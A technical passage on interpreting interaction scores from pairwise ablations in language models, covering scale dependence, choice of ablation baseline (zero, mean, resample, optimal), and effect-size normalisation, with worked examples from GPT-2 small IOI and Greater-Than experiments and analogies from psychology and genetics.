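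Passing the test on accuracy proves little, because accuracy on a single prompt is either 0 or 1, so every non-zero score passes. Two independent heads that each add 2 logits to a starting difference of −3 look like a perfect AND pair on accuracy, but their logit differences of 1, −1, −1 and −3 fail the test. Researchers should apply the test to the finest measure they have.

### Two published sets of damages

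If both single ablations do damage and the joint damage is no larger than the larger single damage, the components are complements on every scale. If the joint damage is larger, the sign depends on the scale. A negative score, which indicates redundancy, can keep its sign on every scale only if ablating at least one of the components alone does no damage. Otherwise the intact run scores higher than both single-ablation runs, and some change of scale makes the score positive. A change of scale can therefore reverse the sign of the −57.5-point score between the previous-token head and its 24 neighbours in GPT-2, since ablating either the head or its neighbours alone destroyed part of the ability.

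The table applies the test to two sets of average damages from Vaidyanathan and colleagues. One set comes from ablating the IOI circuit and all the other heads. The other comes from ablating two MLP layers in the Greater-Than task, in which a model must complete a span of years with a later year. Performance is measured relative to the intact run.

| Run | IOI: circuit and other heads | Greater-Than: two MLP layers |
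|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 0 | 0 |
| Less damaging single ablation | −1.44 | −0.374 |
| More damaging single ablation | −4.75 | −0.517 |
| Both ablated | −3.68 | −1.107 |
| **Interaction score** | **+2.5** | **−0.216** |
| **Sign on other scales** | always positive | depends on the scale |

In the IOI task, ablating both the circuit and the other heads does less damage than ablating the circuit alone, so the two groups count as complements. The other heads help when the circuit is intact but hurt when it is ablated, while the circuit helps whether or not the other heads are intact.

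The two MLP layers look like substitutes, but their top gap is 0.374 and their bottom gap is 0.590, so a fairly mild rescaling reverses the sign. Exponentiating the four values, which converts logit differences to odds, gives 1, 0.688, 0.596 and 0.331, and the score becomes 1 − 0.688 − 0.596 + 0.331 = +0.05.

A change of scale could also reverse the sign of the +1.806 score for the heads and anchors in AlphaMed-8B, because their joint damage of 5.822 is slightly more than the 5.557 from ablating the heads alone. The new scale would have to stretch the bottom gap nearly eight times as much as the top one.

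### Averages, other answers and baselines

Published scores are usually averages over prompts, and rescaling an average is different from averaging rescaled values. Here are two made-up prompts with two possible answers. The four middle columns are logit differences.

| Prompt | Both | Only i | Only j | Neither | Score in logit difference | Score in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 | +6 | +0.03 |
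| Hard | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −0.38 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | +2 | −0.17 |

The average logit differences count as complements, but the average interaction score in probability is negative. The easy prompt counts as complements and the hard one as substitutes. The easy prompt has very little effect on the average score in probability because the model gives the answer a probability near 1 in all four runs.

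The remedy is to test each prompt separately and report the share that pass with each sign. If every prompt passes with the same sign, the average score has that sign on every scale. On 860 of 1,000 IOI prompt pairs, ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. Those pairs may not all pass, because passing also requires that the other heads help while the circuit is intact. The other heads do help on average, but perhaps not on every one of those pairs.

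A language model also assigns probability to thousands of tokens, so the probability of the right answer depends on more than one logit difference. For instance, a head that raises the logits of all names equally makes "Mary" more probable without changing the difference between "Mary" and "John". A pair that passes in logit difference can therefore have the opposite sign in probability. But a result in probability carries over to the log-probability of the same token, because log-probability increases with probability.

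The test also doesn't show whether the sign would survive a change of ablation baseline. Replacing a head's output with zeros instead of a mean produces new runs, which may come in a different order. As Aghilar and colleagues put it, the distribution that supplies the replacement values defines the quantity being estimated. The sign could also change with the prompts, the context or the wrong answer used in the logit difference.

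### Removable interactions in psychology

Psychologists have discussed this problem for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which recall drops further between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another. Recall probability is only an indicator of the information stored in memory, and the curve connecting the two may not be straight, so the larger drop does not establish that people forget faster in that condition. Loftus drew three curves that flatten towards the top. The difference in forgetting also held for stored information under one curve, disappeared under another, and reversed under the third.

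Loftus concluded that if all we know about the curve is that it is increasing, we can interpret only "crossover" interactions, in which the order of one factor's levels depends on the other factor. These are the patterns that pass the ordering test.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction "removable" if some increasing transformation makes it vanish. They added a borderline category for cases in which one factor has no effect at one level of the other, as in perfect AND and OR pairs. The category was meant to stop researchers from claiming a non-removable interaction merely because one condition was too easy or too hard for differences to show. They classified only four of the 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of a journal on ageing as clearly non-removable.

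*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) gives a quick way to spot failures: the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two design is always uninterpretable. For ablations, the three effects are the interaction score and, for each component, the sum of its effects with the other intact and ablated. In the made-up example, these are 1.1, 2.1 and 1.9, ignoring signs, so the interaction is the smallest and cannot pass. An interaction always passes if it is larger than at least one component's sum, because that component's effects with the other intact and ablated must then have opposite signs.

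Measurement error also matters because, as Loftus pointed out, sample means can form an interpretable interaction when the population means don't. This problem applies to averages over prompts, which have sampling error, but not to the four runs on a single prompt with fixed replacement values.

### Gene deletions

Geneticists run the same kind of experiment by deleting two genes, singly and together, and measuring how fast the cells grow. *Defining genetic interaction* (Mani, St. Onge et al., 2008) compares four rules for predicting the double mutant's growth rate if the genes don't interact. With normal growth set to 1 and the single mutants growing at rates a and b, three of the predictions are a + b − 1 (the Additive rule), ab (the Product rule) and the smaller of a and b (the Min rule). The interaction score used here is the double mutant's observed rate minus the Additive prediction.

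Suppose the single mutants grow at 0.6 and 0.5, relative to 1 for the wild type, and the double mutant grows at 0.2. Under the Additive rule, the expected growth of the double mutant is 0.1, so the genes look like complements. Under the Product rule it is 0.3, so they look like substitutes, which geneticists call "synergistic" because the double mutant is sicker than expected. The ordering test predicts this disagreement because the single mutants' values both lie between those of the wild type and the double mutant.

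The choice of rule made a large difference in real data. Mani and colleagues checked 63 weak interactions from an earlier yeast study against separate growth measurements. They confirmed 53 under the Min rule but only 21 under the Product rule.

If both deletions are harmful, the Min rule and the ordering test use the same threshold but label the cases differently. When a double mutant grows exactly as fast as the slower single mutant, Min classes the two genes as non-interacting, while the ordering test classes them as complements. The data favour the second reading. Mani and colleagues found 12 gene pairs that interacted under the Additive or Product rule but not under Min, and 10 of them shared a specific biological function, compared with only 35 of all 323 pairs. The sample is small and consists of genes related to DNA repair, but it suggests that complements that hold on any scale can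 reflect real functional links.

In evolutionary biology, *Sign epistasis and genetic constraint on evolutionary trajectories* (Weinreich, Watson and Chao, 2005) distinguishes sign epistasis, where a mutation is beneficial on some genetic backgrounds and harmful on others, from magnitude epistasis, where only the size of its effect varies. For example, one mutation in an HIV enzyme lowers the virus's resistance to the drug saquinavir by itself but raises it when either of two other mutations is present. The distinction matters for evolution because natural selection can block a path of successive mutations only if one of the steps is harmful.

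### The case for a natural scale

An obvious objection is that the test is too strict. If the effects of components that don't interact add on one particular scale, a departure from additivity on that scale is evidence of interaction, whatever happens on scales that nobody has reason to use. Requiring the sign to stay the same under every increasing function discards this evidence. A score of −1.1 in logit difference shouldn't lose its meaning because some contrived function would reverse its sign.

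Genetics offers some support for this view. *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* (2025) derives the Product rule from models of how cells grow. Under that rule, the effects of two unrelated deletions add when growth rate is measured on a log scale, so the choice of scale has a mechanistic basis. A similar argument for using the logit difference in transformers is that it is close to linear in the residual stream.

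Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt that a single proper scale exists. Response times may reflect how fast a person accumulates evidence, which may reflect neural firing, and effects that add at one of these levels need not add at another. The same doubt applies to transformers. The logit difference is a natural scale for name movers, which write almost directly to the output, but less obviously so for a duplicate-token head, whose signal must pass through the attention of later heads before it affects the answer.

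Failing the ordering test is not evidence against an interaction. A score that fails can still support a claim about the heads, but the claim must name the scale and justify that choice. Wagenmakers and colleagues also recommend trying several plausible transformations. This check is weaker than the ordering test, but many more results can pass it.

Knowing only the general shape of the curve that relates a measure to the underlying quantity can also be enough to settle an interaction's sign. Loftus showed that if the measure flattens out as the quantity rises, the only interactions in doubt are those whose plotted lines converge towards the top. For two helpful components, these are the negative scores. With two possible answers, log-probability flattens out as the logit difference rises. If two helpful heads have a positive score in log-probability on a prompt, they must therefore also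 have a positive score in logit difference, but a negative score in log-probability could come from heads whose effects on the logit difference add.

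## Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Changing the ablation baseline changes the inputs to later layers in the three runs that involve an ablation, whereas changing the scale does not. To judge whether an interaction score would keep its sign under a different baseline, we need to know what each baseline does to the network.

### What each baseline removes and adds

We can split a component's output on a prompt into its average over many prompts and its deviation from that average. The average carries no information about the current prompt, but later layers still receive it. The baselines treat these two parts differently.

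| Baseline | Removes | Leaves in | Can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Both the average and the deviation | Nothing | An input that later layers never receive in normal use |
| Mean | The deviation | The average, including whatever the reference prompts have in common | A blend that the component never outputs |
| Resample, random prompt | The link to the current prompt | The component's usual range of outputs | Specific information about the wrong prompt |
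| Resample, matched prompt | Information that differs between the two prompts | Everything that the two prompts share | False information on the point that differs |
| Optimal | The link to the current prompt | A constant chosen to do the least harm | A helpful or neutral value that the component may never output |

The table has two rows for resampling because researchers use the word for two procedures. Some take the replacement from a random prompt in the dataset, while others take it from a prompt built to match the original, such as the same sentence with different names. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call a baseline "total" if the replacement doesn't depend on the current prompt. Matched resampling is only "partial" because the matched prompt shares most of the original's words, so the replacement may still contain information useful for the task.

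### Why later layers need the average

Training adjusts each layer to the inputs it usually gets, which include the average outputs of all earlier components. If a head always writes a value of about 2 in some direction, a later unit that reads this direction will have a threshold suited to that value. Zeroing the head removes the value, and the later unit may then respond in a way it never does on any real prompt. Researchers call such an input off-distribution.

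A pruning experiment shows how much this can matter. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, cut GPT-2 small down to the parts needed for a single task. One task was to predict the last letter of a three-letter acronym, such as the "O" in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO". They ablated each component in turn, from the last layer to the first, and permanently removed it if the output distribution changed by less than a chosen threshold.

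Zero ablation is the same as removing a component, while mean ablation also adds the component's average output to the residual stream as a fixed vector. Accuracy collapsed under zero ablation once the model had shrunk by more than about 20%. With mean ablation, a model 33% smaller than the original kept 100% accuracy with all of the MLP layers but only two of the 144 attention heads.

So fixed vectors could replace 142 heads on this task. But the averages came from acronym prompts, so they may include information that all such prompts share, for example that a capital letter should come next. A mean over ordinary text might not have worked as well.

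Mean ablation can be off-distribution too. If a head outputs +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, its average is 0, a value it never produces.

### A reversal inside the network

Suppose that two heads each output 3 on the current prompt and 2 on average. A later unit adds the two outputs, subtracts 4, and applies the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). The logit difference depends linearly on the result. With both heads intact, the unit's value is σ(3 + 3 − 4) = σ(2) = 0.881. The other runs depend on the baseline:

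| Baseline | Both intact | One intact | Neither intact | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (replace with 2) | σ(2) = 0.881 | σ(1) = 0.731 | σ(0) = 0.500 | −0.08 |
| Constant 1 | σ(2) = 0.881 | σ(0) = 0.500 | σ(−2) = 0.119 | 0 |
| Zero | σ(2) = 0.881 | σ(−1) = 0.269 | σ(−4) = 0.018 | +0.36 |

The heads are substitutes under mean ablation and complements under zero ablation. The reason is the same as in the curvature rule for probabilities, but here the curve is inside the network. Mean ablation keeps the unit's input between 0 and 2, where the curve flattens. Zero ablation moves the input down to −4, so the runs also cover the part where the curve bends upwards.

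Switching from probabilities to logits doesn't help, because the output is already in logits. If the logit difference is five times the unit's value plus a constant, the scores are −0.41 and +1.80. Undoing the S-curve would bring both scores to zero, but a researcher would first have to find the unit and separate its contribution from everything else that affects the logits.

Both scores are correct, but they describe different counterfactuals. When we measure what the heads contribute beyond their usual output, one head already takes the unit most of the way to its ceiling, and the other adds less. When we measure what they contribute compared with no output, one head leaves the unit well below its midpoint, and it takes both to turn it on. Saying that "the heads interact positively" is therefore incomplete unless we specify the counterfactual.

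For the other baselines, suppose both heads output 3 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half. The constants that minimise the squared error in the unit's value are then both 2, so optimal ablation agrees with mean ablation. For resampling, take a prompt where both heads output 3. Replacing one head's output with its output on a random prompt leaves the unit at 0.881 half of the time and at 0.500 the other half, an average of 0.690. Replacing both gives an average of 0.500, so the score is 0.881 − 0.690 − 0.690 + 0.500, which is zero up to rounding. The same two heads can therefore be classed as substitutes, complements or independent, depending on the baseline.

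### Which prompt the replacement comes from

With resampling, whether redundancy is visible can depend on the source prompt. For example, two heads might both write +1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John". A later unit adds the two values and limits the total to between −1 and 1. On a "Mary" prompt with both heads intact, the total is 2, which the unit reduces to 1.

If the replacements come from a prompt with three unrelated names, where each head writes 0, the result is 1 when either or both heads are intact and 0 when neither is. The interaction score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, the same as for a perfect OR pair.

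If the replacement values come from a prompt whose answer is "John" instead, replacing one head makes the two heads' values cancel, and the result is 0. Replacing both gives −1. The score is 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0, which suggests that the heads are independent. Either head is enough when the other contributes nothing, but not when the other supports the wrong name. A researcher who used only the "John" prompts would miss this redundancy, because each single ablation adds a conflicting signal as well as removing the right one.

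### One source prompt or two

When researchers resample a pair of components, they must also decide whether both replacements come from the same source prompt. The two single-ablation runs need only one replacement each, so this choice changes the score only through the run that ablates both components.

Consider a unit that computes the product of two signals, a and b, which are always equal. Both are +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, so the product is always 1. If we replace only a with its value on a random prompt, it matches b half of the time, and the average product is 0. The same is true if we replace only b. When we replace both, the result depends on the sources:

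| Source of the two replacements | Both intact | One intact | Neither intact | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same prompt | 1 | 0 | 1 | +2 |
| Two independent prompts | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

If both replacements come from the same prompt, they always match, so their product is 1 and the behaviour returns in full. The joint damage is then zero, even though each single ablation causes a damage of 1. Independent replacements match only half the time, so the damage remains.

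The unit depends on whether the two signals agree, regardless of whether they are positive or negative. Shared resampling breaks the link between the pair and the current prompt but keeps the two signals consistent with each other. Independent resampling breaks that consistency too. Independent sources are therefore better for testing whether the network relies on agreement within the pair. Shared sources are better for testing what would happen if both components had processed a different prompt, and they avoid combinations of outputs that no single prompt could produce.

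In this example the score is positive either way, but the sign could easily change. If each single ablation had left performance at 0.75 instead of 0, a joint result of 1 would give a score of +0.5 and a joint result of 0 would give −0.5.

In their IOI experiments, Vaidyanathan and colleagues took all the replacements for a prompt from the single corrupted prompt paired with it. This may be relevant to their finding that replacing all 144 heads does less damage than replacing the 26 circuit heads alone. Replacing every head keeps the outputs consistent with each other because they all come from the same prompt, while replacing only the circuit heads makes their outputs conflict with those of the other 118. Repeating the experiment with an independent source for each group would show how much of the +2.5 score comes from this consistency.

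### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two effects. *Deletion* is the loss of information that the component normally provides about the prompt. *Spoofing* is the harm done by the replacement value itself. It may make the network treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with information from the remaining components and produce a state that the network never reached in training.

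"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" argues that a component's importance should be measured by how well the model could do without the component's information, and that any worse result reflects a bad choice of replacement. Optimal ablation therefore replaces the component's output with the constant that minimises the average loss, measured as the distance from the intact model's predictions. No other total ablation can do less damage on average, because a random replacement draws from a set of constants, and its average damage can't be lower than that of the best constant in the set. Any additional damage from zero, mean or random resample ablation is spoofing, which means it comes from the replacement value rather than from the missing information.

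They measured this on IOI for the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small. The middle column below gives the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each baseline, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each baseline's ranking of the components matches the ranking from matched prompts with random names (1 means identical).

| Baseline | Optimal damage as a share of this baseline's damage | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
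|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample, random IOI prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over prompts with random names | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Resample, matched prompt with random names | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing accounts for about 89% of the damage from zero ablation and about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation. The true shares may be slightly higher, because Li and Janson find the constants by gradient descent, which may not reach the best ones. Because the correlation for zero ablation is low, a researcher who zeroes heads and one who uses matched prompts can identify different heads as important.

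The choice of baseline also matters for whole circuits. Li and Janson compared the hand-built IOI circuit with circuits that an algorithm had optimised for each baseline. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the hand-built one. Under the other baselines, even circuits with fewer connections had 84% to 85% less loss. The hand-built circuit can therefore look nearly as good as possible or very poor, depending on the baseline.

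Spoofing can raise or lower an interaction score. If each replacement does a fixed amount of extra harm, the extra harm adds up and cancels out of the score. If both replacements disrupt the same later unit and the first one does most of the harm, the joint damage is less than the sum and the score rises. If the later unit still works with one odd input but fails with two, the joint damage exceeds the sum and the score falls.

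### The trouble with refitting the constants

Optimal ablation has a complication of its own when we score pairs. The best constant for component i depends on what else is ablated. Li and Janson meet the same problem when searching for circuits, where they consider it intractable to optimise the constants for every candidate. A pair has only three ablated runs, so refitting is affordable, but the researcher still has to choose among three procedures:

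- Fit each component's constant with the other component intact, and reuse both constants in the joint run.
- Fit new constants for every run.
- Fit both constants together in the joint run, and reuse them in the single runs.

The interaction score is the sum of the two single damages minus the joint damage. Compared with fitting every run, reusing the single-run constants can only increase the joint damage, which lowers the score. Reusing the joint constants can only increase the single damages, which raises it. The scores therefore follow the order of the list, from lowest to highest, if the performance measure uses the same loss and prompts as the fitting.

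The product unit shows how large the gap can be. Damage here is the average squared error from the correct product, which is 1. If we replace only a with a constant c, the product is c on half the prompts and −c on the rest, so the damage is 1 + c², which is lowest at c = 0, where it equals 1. If we replace both signals with 1, the product is always correct and the damage is 0.

| How the constants are chosen | Damage from each single ablation | Joint damage | Interaction score |
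|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted singly and reused | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Fitted for each run | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| Fitted jointly and reused | 2 | 0 | +4 |

A paper that reports an interaction under "optimal ablation" needs to state which of these it used. Fitting the constants anew in every run follows the original definition most closely, since each run then shows the best the network can do without the ablated information. But it also allows the two constants to be chosen to work well together, which may account for part of a positive score.

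### Levels, contrasts and the search for a sign rule

Abdallah Khemais's *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* restates a result that explains why zeroing and patching can disagree even about a single component. Suppose a component adds α(x) to the logit difference on prompt x, and the other components' outputs don't depend on it. Copying its output from prompt A into prompt B changes B's logit difference by α(A) − α(B), the difference between its contributions on the two prompts, whereas zeroing it on prompt B changes the logit difference by −α(B), which depends only on its contribution on B.

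The effect of zeroing a component and the effect of patching it don't limit each other. If a component adds 3 on both prompts, zeroing it has a large effect and patching it has none. If it adds 3 on prompt A and nothing on prompt B, patching its value from A into B has a large effect, but zeroing it on B has none.

Khemais then compared the two operations in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 28 layers. For each of five IOI examples, Khemais searched 364 heads and MLP layers for six components whose outputs, copied from one version of the sentence into another, restored as much of the original answer as possible. Khemais also set the same six components to zero on the original sentence. The effects of copying and zeroing differed by 0.224 to 0.852, where 1 is full restoration.

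The example with the names Anna and Mike had the largest gap. Copying the six components' outputs was enough to restore the answer completely, but setting all six to zero still left 76% of the original difference between the model's outputs on the two sentences.

The two experiments differ in more than their replacement values. The patching experiment restores components in a corrupted run (denoising), while the zeroing experiment removes them from a normal one (noising). Denoising and noising can give different results even with the same replacement values, so some of the gap may not come from using zeros. A cleaner test would remove the six components from the normal run in both cases, replacing their outputs once with zeros and once with outputs from the other sentence.

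Khemais also asked whether the sign of an interaction can be predicted from the single damages, using the sign of either their product or their sum. In the example with Sarah and Tom, zeroing a head and zeroing an MLP layer each lowered the logit difference, so both rules predicted positive excess damage, but the measured excess damage was −0.117 (an interaction score of +0.117). The sum had the right sign in the other two examples to which the test applied, but Khemais notes that three cases are too few to support a statistical conclusion.

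A better reason to doubt that a simple rule exists is that the interaction between components in two different layers depends on how much of the change in the earlier one reaches the later one, and on how strongly the later one responds. The single damages measure neither. For the two heads that feed the S-shaped unit, each single ablation does positive damage under both mean and zero ablation, but the interaction score is negative under one and positive under the other. No rule based only on the signs of the single damages can be right in both cases.

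### How well the baselines agree in practice

Published comparisons are more reassuring than these examples, though they are limited in what they test. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions, in five models with up to four billion parameters. They removed each task's circuit, replacing it first with zeros and then with averages over corrupted prompts, and measured the loss of accuracy on every task. This gave 180 pairs of results for each type of circuit.

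The results under zero and mean ablation were highly correlated. The correlation was between 0.90 and 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLP layers, depending on how the circuit was chosen, and between 0.80 and 0.98 for circuits made of single neurons. Some effects differed in size. With one method of finding neuron circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit under zero ablation, and by 36.1 points more under mean ablation. But the paper's conclusions about which circuits matter, and for which tasks, were the same under both.

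These correlations concern the damage from whole circuits, and a high correlation between damages doesn't mean that interaction scores will agree. Suppose that for every ablation of one or both components in a pair,

zero damage = m × mean damage + k

with fixed numbers m and k. The damages are then perfectly correlated if m is positive. In the interaction score, k enters twice with a plus sign, through the single damages, and once with a minus sign, through the joint damage:

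zero score = m × mean score + k

A correlation doesn't depend on k, but an interaction score includes all of it. In the example with the S-shaped unit, the single and joint damages are 0.150 and 0.381 under mean ablation, and 0.612 and 0.863 under zero ablation. These figures fit the formula with m = 1.09 and k = 0.45. The correlation is perfect, but k is large enough to change the score from −0.08 under mean ablation to +0.36 under zero ablation.

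The best available evidence for pairs comes from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who ablated the first four MLP layers of GPT-2 small in pairs on the Greater-Than task. They measured performance as the average logit of the year endings above the starting year minus the average logit of the rest. They replaced each ablated layer's output with either its mean over prompts whose starting year ended in 01 or its output on the one such prompt matched to the current sentence. The table gives their results as interaction scores.

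| MLP layers | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | +0.286 | +0.282 |
| 0 and 2 | +0.391 | +0.429 |
| 0 and 3 | +0.361 | +0.394 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.216 | −0.194 |
| 1 and 3 | +0.039 | +0.057 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.134 | −0.087 |

All six pairs have the same sign under both baselines, and every 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The positive scores fit an earlier description of these layers as a chain in which each layer mostly relies on those before it, but the negative scores do not. Layers 2 and 3 would be complements if they were only links in a chain, yet each matters more when the other is ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that layer 2 partly compensates for layers 1 and 3.

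The sizes are less stable than the signs. Under resampling, the score for layers 2 and 3 is about a third smaller, and the score for layers 1 and 3 is nearly 50% larger. The comparison is a fairly weak test because both baselines use the same set of prompts. These prompts follow one template and all have a starting year that ends in 01, so a layer's output on one of them is probably close to its average over all of them. Both replacements in a pair also come from the same matched prompt, so independent sources might give different signs. Zero ablation would be a stricter test because it would also remove the average.

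### Choosing a baseline

Zero ablation is easiest to justify when someone intends to delete the component. It shows what the network would do without those weights, and it needs no reference prompts, so different research groups will always use the same replacement. If the plan allows a fixed vector in the component's place, as in the acronym experiment, mean or optimal ablation is a better guide to how the network would behave.

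Mean ablation is useful for measuring what a component contributes on a particular prompt beyond what it contributes on all prompts. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time if the reference set is fixed. Two components that both supply information common to all the reference prompts may appear to do nothing.

Resampling has the advantage that every replacement is a real output of the component. With matched prompts, researchers can also choose which information to change, which makes the result easier to interpret. Li and Janson object that researchers have to design suitable prompts for each task, and that suitable pairs may not exist for broad behaviours. Random prompts avoid this work, but they introduce more unrelated false information, and researchers need to average the score over many of them.

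Of the four methods, optimal ablation best separates the effect of losing information from the harm done by the replacement value. It takes more compute, and its definition doesn't require the constant to be close to values that later layers normally receive. The constant also depends on the loss used to choose it, so constants that keep the whole output distribution close to the original may not be the ones that least damage a logit difference.

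If a pair's score has the same sign under several baselines, the sign probably isn't an artifact of one replacement value. The evidence is stronger when the baselines have different weaknesses. For example, agreement between zero ablation and matched resampling is stronger evidence than agreement between two mean ablations computed over similar prompts.

But agreement between baselines doesn't identify the mechanism. Suppose the S-shaped unit subtracted 1 instead of 4. The score would then be −0.02 under mean ablation and −0.50 under zero ablation, so the heads would count as substitutes under both. Yet neither head takes over from the other, because each outputs 3 whenever it is intact. Both scores are negative because the unit is close to its ceiling when both heads are intact. The baselines also share the same prompts, output measure and context, so an artifact from any of these can appear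 under all of them.

When zero and mean ablation disagree, researchers can test whether the average causes the difference by subtracting only the average from a component's output and leaving the deviation in place. In the original example, this changes a head's output from 3 to 1 and lowers the unit from 0.88 to 0.50, a drop of 0.38. Removing only the deviation lowers the unit by 0.15, so the unit depends more on the constant part of the head's output than on the part that varies with the prompt. A large positive score under zero ablation may therefore be weak evidence of how the heads handle information.

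## How large a score has to be to mean something

An interaction score has the same units as the output measure, so its size means little without a comparison. GPT-2 small's logit difference between the right and wrong names is normally 3.56. S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5 have an interaction score of +0.503, about 14% of that difference. Heads 7.3 and 2.2 have a score of +0.004, or about 0.1%. Both scores have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, but the second is too small to matter for the task.

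### Comparing a score with the effects behind it

The score is component i's effect with j intact minus its effect with j ablated. If i never hurts performance, neither effect is negative. A positive score then can't exceed i's effect with j intact, and the size of a negative score can't exceed i's effect with j ablated. Dividing the score by the larger of the two effects therefore gives a share between −1 and +1. The share is +1 for a perfect AND pair and −1 for a perfect OR pair.

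The table does this for four heads, using the measurements of Vaidyanathan and colleagues.

| Head | Other component | Effect, other intact | Effect, other ablated | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 (induction) | 8.6 | 1.082 | 0.579 | +0.503 | +46% |
| 6.9 (induction) | 8.6 | 0.443 | 0.148 | +0.295 | +67% |
| 2.2 (previous-token) | 7.3 | 0.059 | 0.055 | +0.004 | +7% |
| 10.2 (backup) | Name movers | 0.052 | 0.312 | −0.260 | −83% |

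Head 5.5 has a larger interaction score with head 8.6 than head 6.9 does, but a larger share of head 6.9's effect depends on 8.6. The score is the relevant measure for questions about the task, and the share is the relevant measure for questions about a head. The share also differs between the two heads in a pair. The score of +0.503 between heads 5.5 and 8.6 is 46% of head 5.5's effect and 41% of head 8.6's.

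The share stops being useful when a component helps in one context and hurts in the other. The effect of backup head 11.2 goes from −0.359 to +0.237 when the name movers are ablated, and its score of −0.596 is about 1.7 times the size of the larger effect. In such cases it is better to report the two effects.

The ratio of joint damage to the sum of the single damages is even less stable. Backup heads 9.7 and 11.2 have single damages of +0.336 and −0.359, which add up to −0.023. If their joint damage were 0.10, the ratio would be −4.3. But the sum is uncertain by about 0.04 if the two errors are independent, so it could easily be +0.010. The ratio would then be +10, while the interaction score would change only from −0.123 to −0.090. The same problem makes the medical models' ratios impossible to compare.

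Gong and colleagues rank backup heads by how much their effect grows, measured as a difference rather than a ratio, partly to avoid dividing by small intact effects. A ratio version did about as well in their tests of whether the selected heads behave like the known backups. Small denominators therefore don't ruin every ranking, but they are more misleading when a reader takes the ratio itself as a measure of strength.

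### Displacement and curvature

A score can be large because the experiment changed the network a lot. The curvature rule that Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved for a head and its bypass (everything that enters the residual stream at that layer by another route) also limits the size of the interaction between them:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (maximum curvature)

Here ‖δ_M‖ is the distance between the head's clean and corrupted outputs, and ‖δ_B‖ is the same distance for the bypass. The curvature is the largest second derivative of the output measure with respect to the residual stream in the region spanned by the four runs.

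When six IOI heads were moved gradually from clean to corrupted outputs, INT changed roughly in a straight line, falling for name mover 9.9 and rising for S-inhibition head 8.6. We would expect a straight line if the average curvature stays about the same, because only one of the two displacements was changing.

Halving both displacements reduces the score to about a quarter but the single effects only to about half, so the score as a share of the single effects also falls by about half. Dividing by the single effects makes the score easier to read, but it doesn't remove the influence of the prompts. The same pair of components can look nearly additive with one corrupted prompt and strongly interacting with another.

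The published comparisons fit this. In GPT-2 small, the rankings of heads by noising and by denoising have a correlation of 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one noun from singular to plural. On the Greater-Than task the correlation is 0.51, and in the much larger GPT-2 XL it is 0.10. Most heads have effects close to zero, though, so a low rank correlation may partly reflect changes in the order of heads that hardly matter.

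Real scores can be far below the limit. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* derives a formula for the maximum curvature of an MLP layer and the normalisation before it, based on the weights and the size of the normalised stream. In five small transformers, the formula gave a value 650 to 2,400 times the largest curvature found by sampling. A researcher can't yet calculate the largest possible score from the weights and report the measured one as a fraction of it.

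### Pairs from different layers

The proof covers a head and its bypass, which meet at one point in the residual stream. The same argument works for two heads in the same layer, because neither reads the other's output. It doesn't work for heads in different layers, because ablating the earlier head can change the later head's output.

To see what this adds, suppose that everything after the later head is linear, so that an output h from that head contributes w·h to the logit difference. Let h be its normal output, h* its output when the earlier head is ablated, and r its replacement value. Then

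score = (w·h − w·r) − (w·h* − w·r) = w·h − w·h*

The score is the part of the later head's contribution that depends on the earlier head. It can be large even if there is no curvature after the later head. Two heads in the same layer would score exactly zero if there were no curvature after them.

This term helps explain why scores on the IOI circuit were typically only 0.007 when researchers forced both heads' outputs, but reached 0.503 when later heads could respond. A score of 0.1 could therefore be unusually large for two heads in layer 9 but ordinary for a head in layer 5 and one in layer 8. Comparing a pair with other pairs from the same two layers makes more sense.

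Khemais gives an exact formula for the interaction between edits in two different layers, as a double integral of a mixed second derivative. To derive a usable upper limit on the interaction from this formula, we need to know how much a change can grow as it passes through the layers between them. Khemais derived such a limit for one attention head's response to a change at one token and checked it at twelve places in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The limit held at all twelve, but its median was 71 times the measured response. If that factor multiplied over five layers, the combined limit would be nearly two billion times too high. Khemais leaves the multi-layer case open.

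### Benchmarks with planted circuits

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured INT in the 129 Tracr benchmark programs. In 99 of them, it was below 0.00001 in size for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where replacing a component changed the output. An interaction can arise in these models only if some operation uses the component's output together with something else that the corruption changes, for example by comparing two counts.

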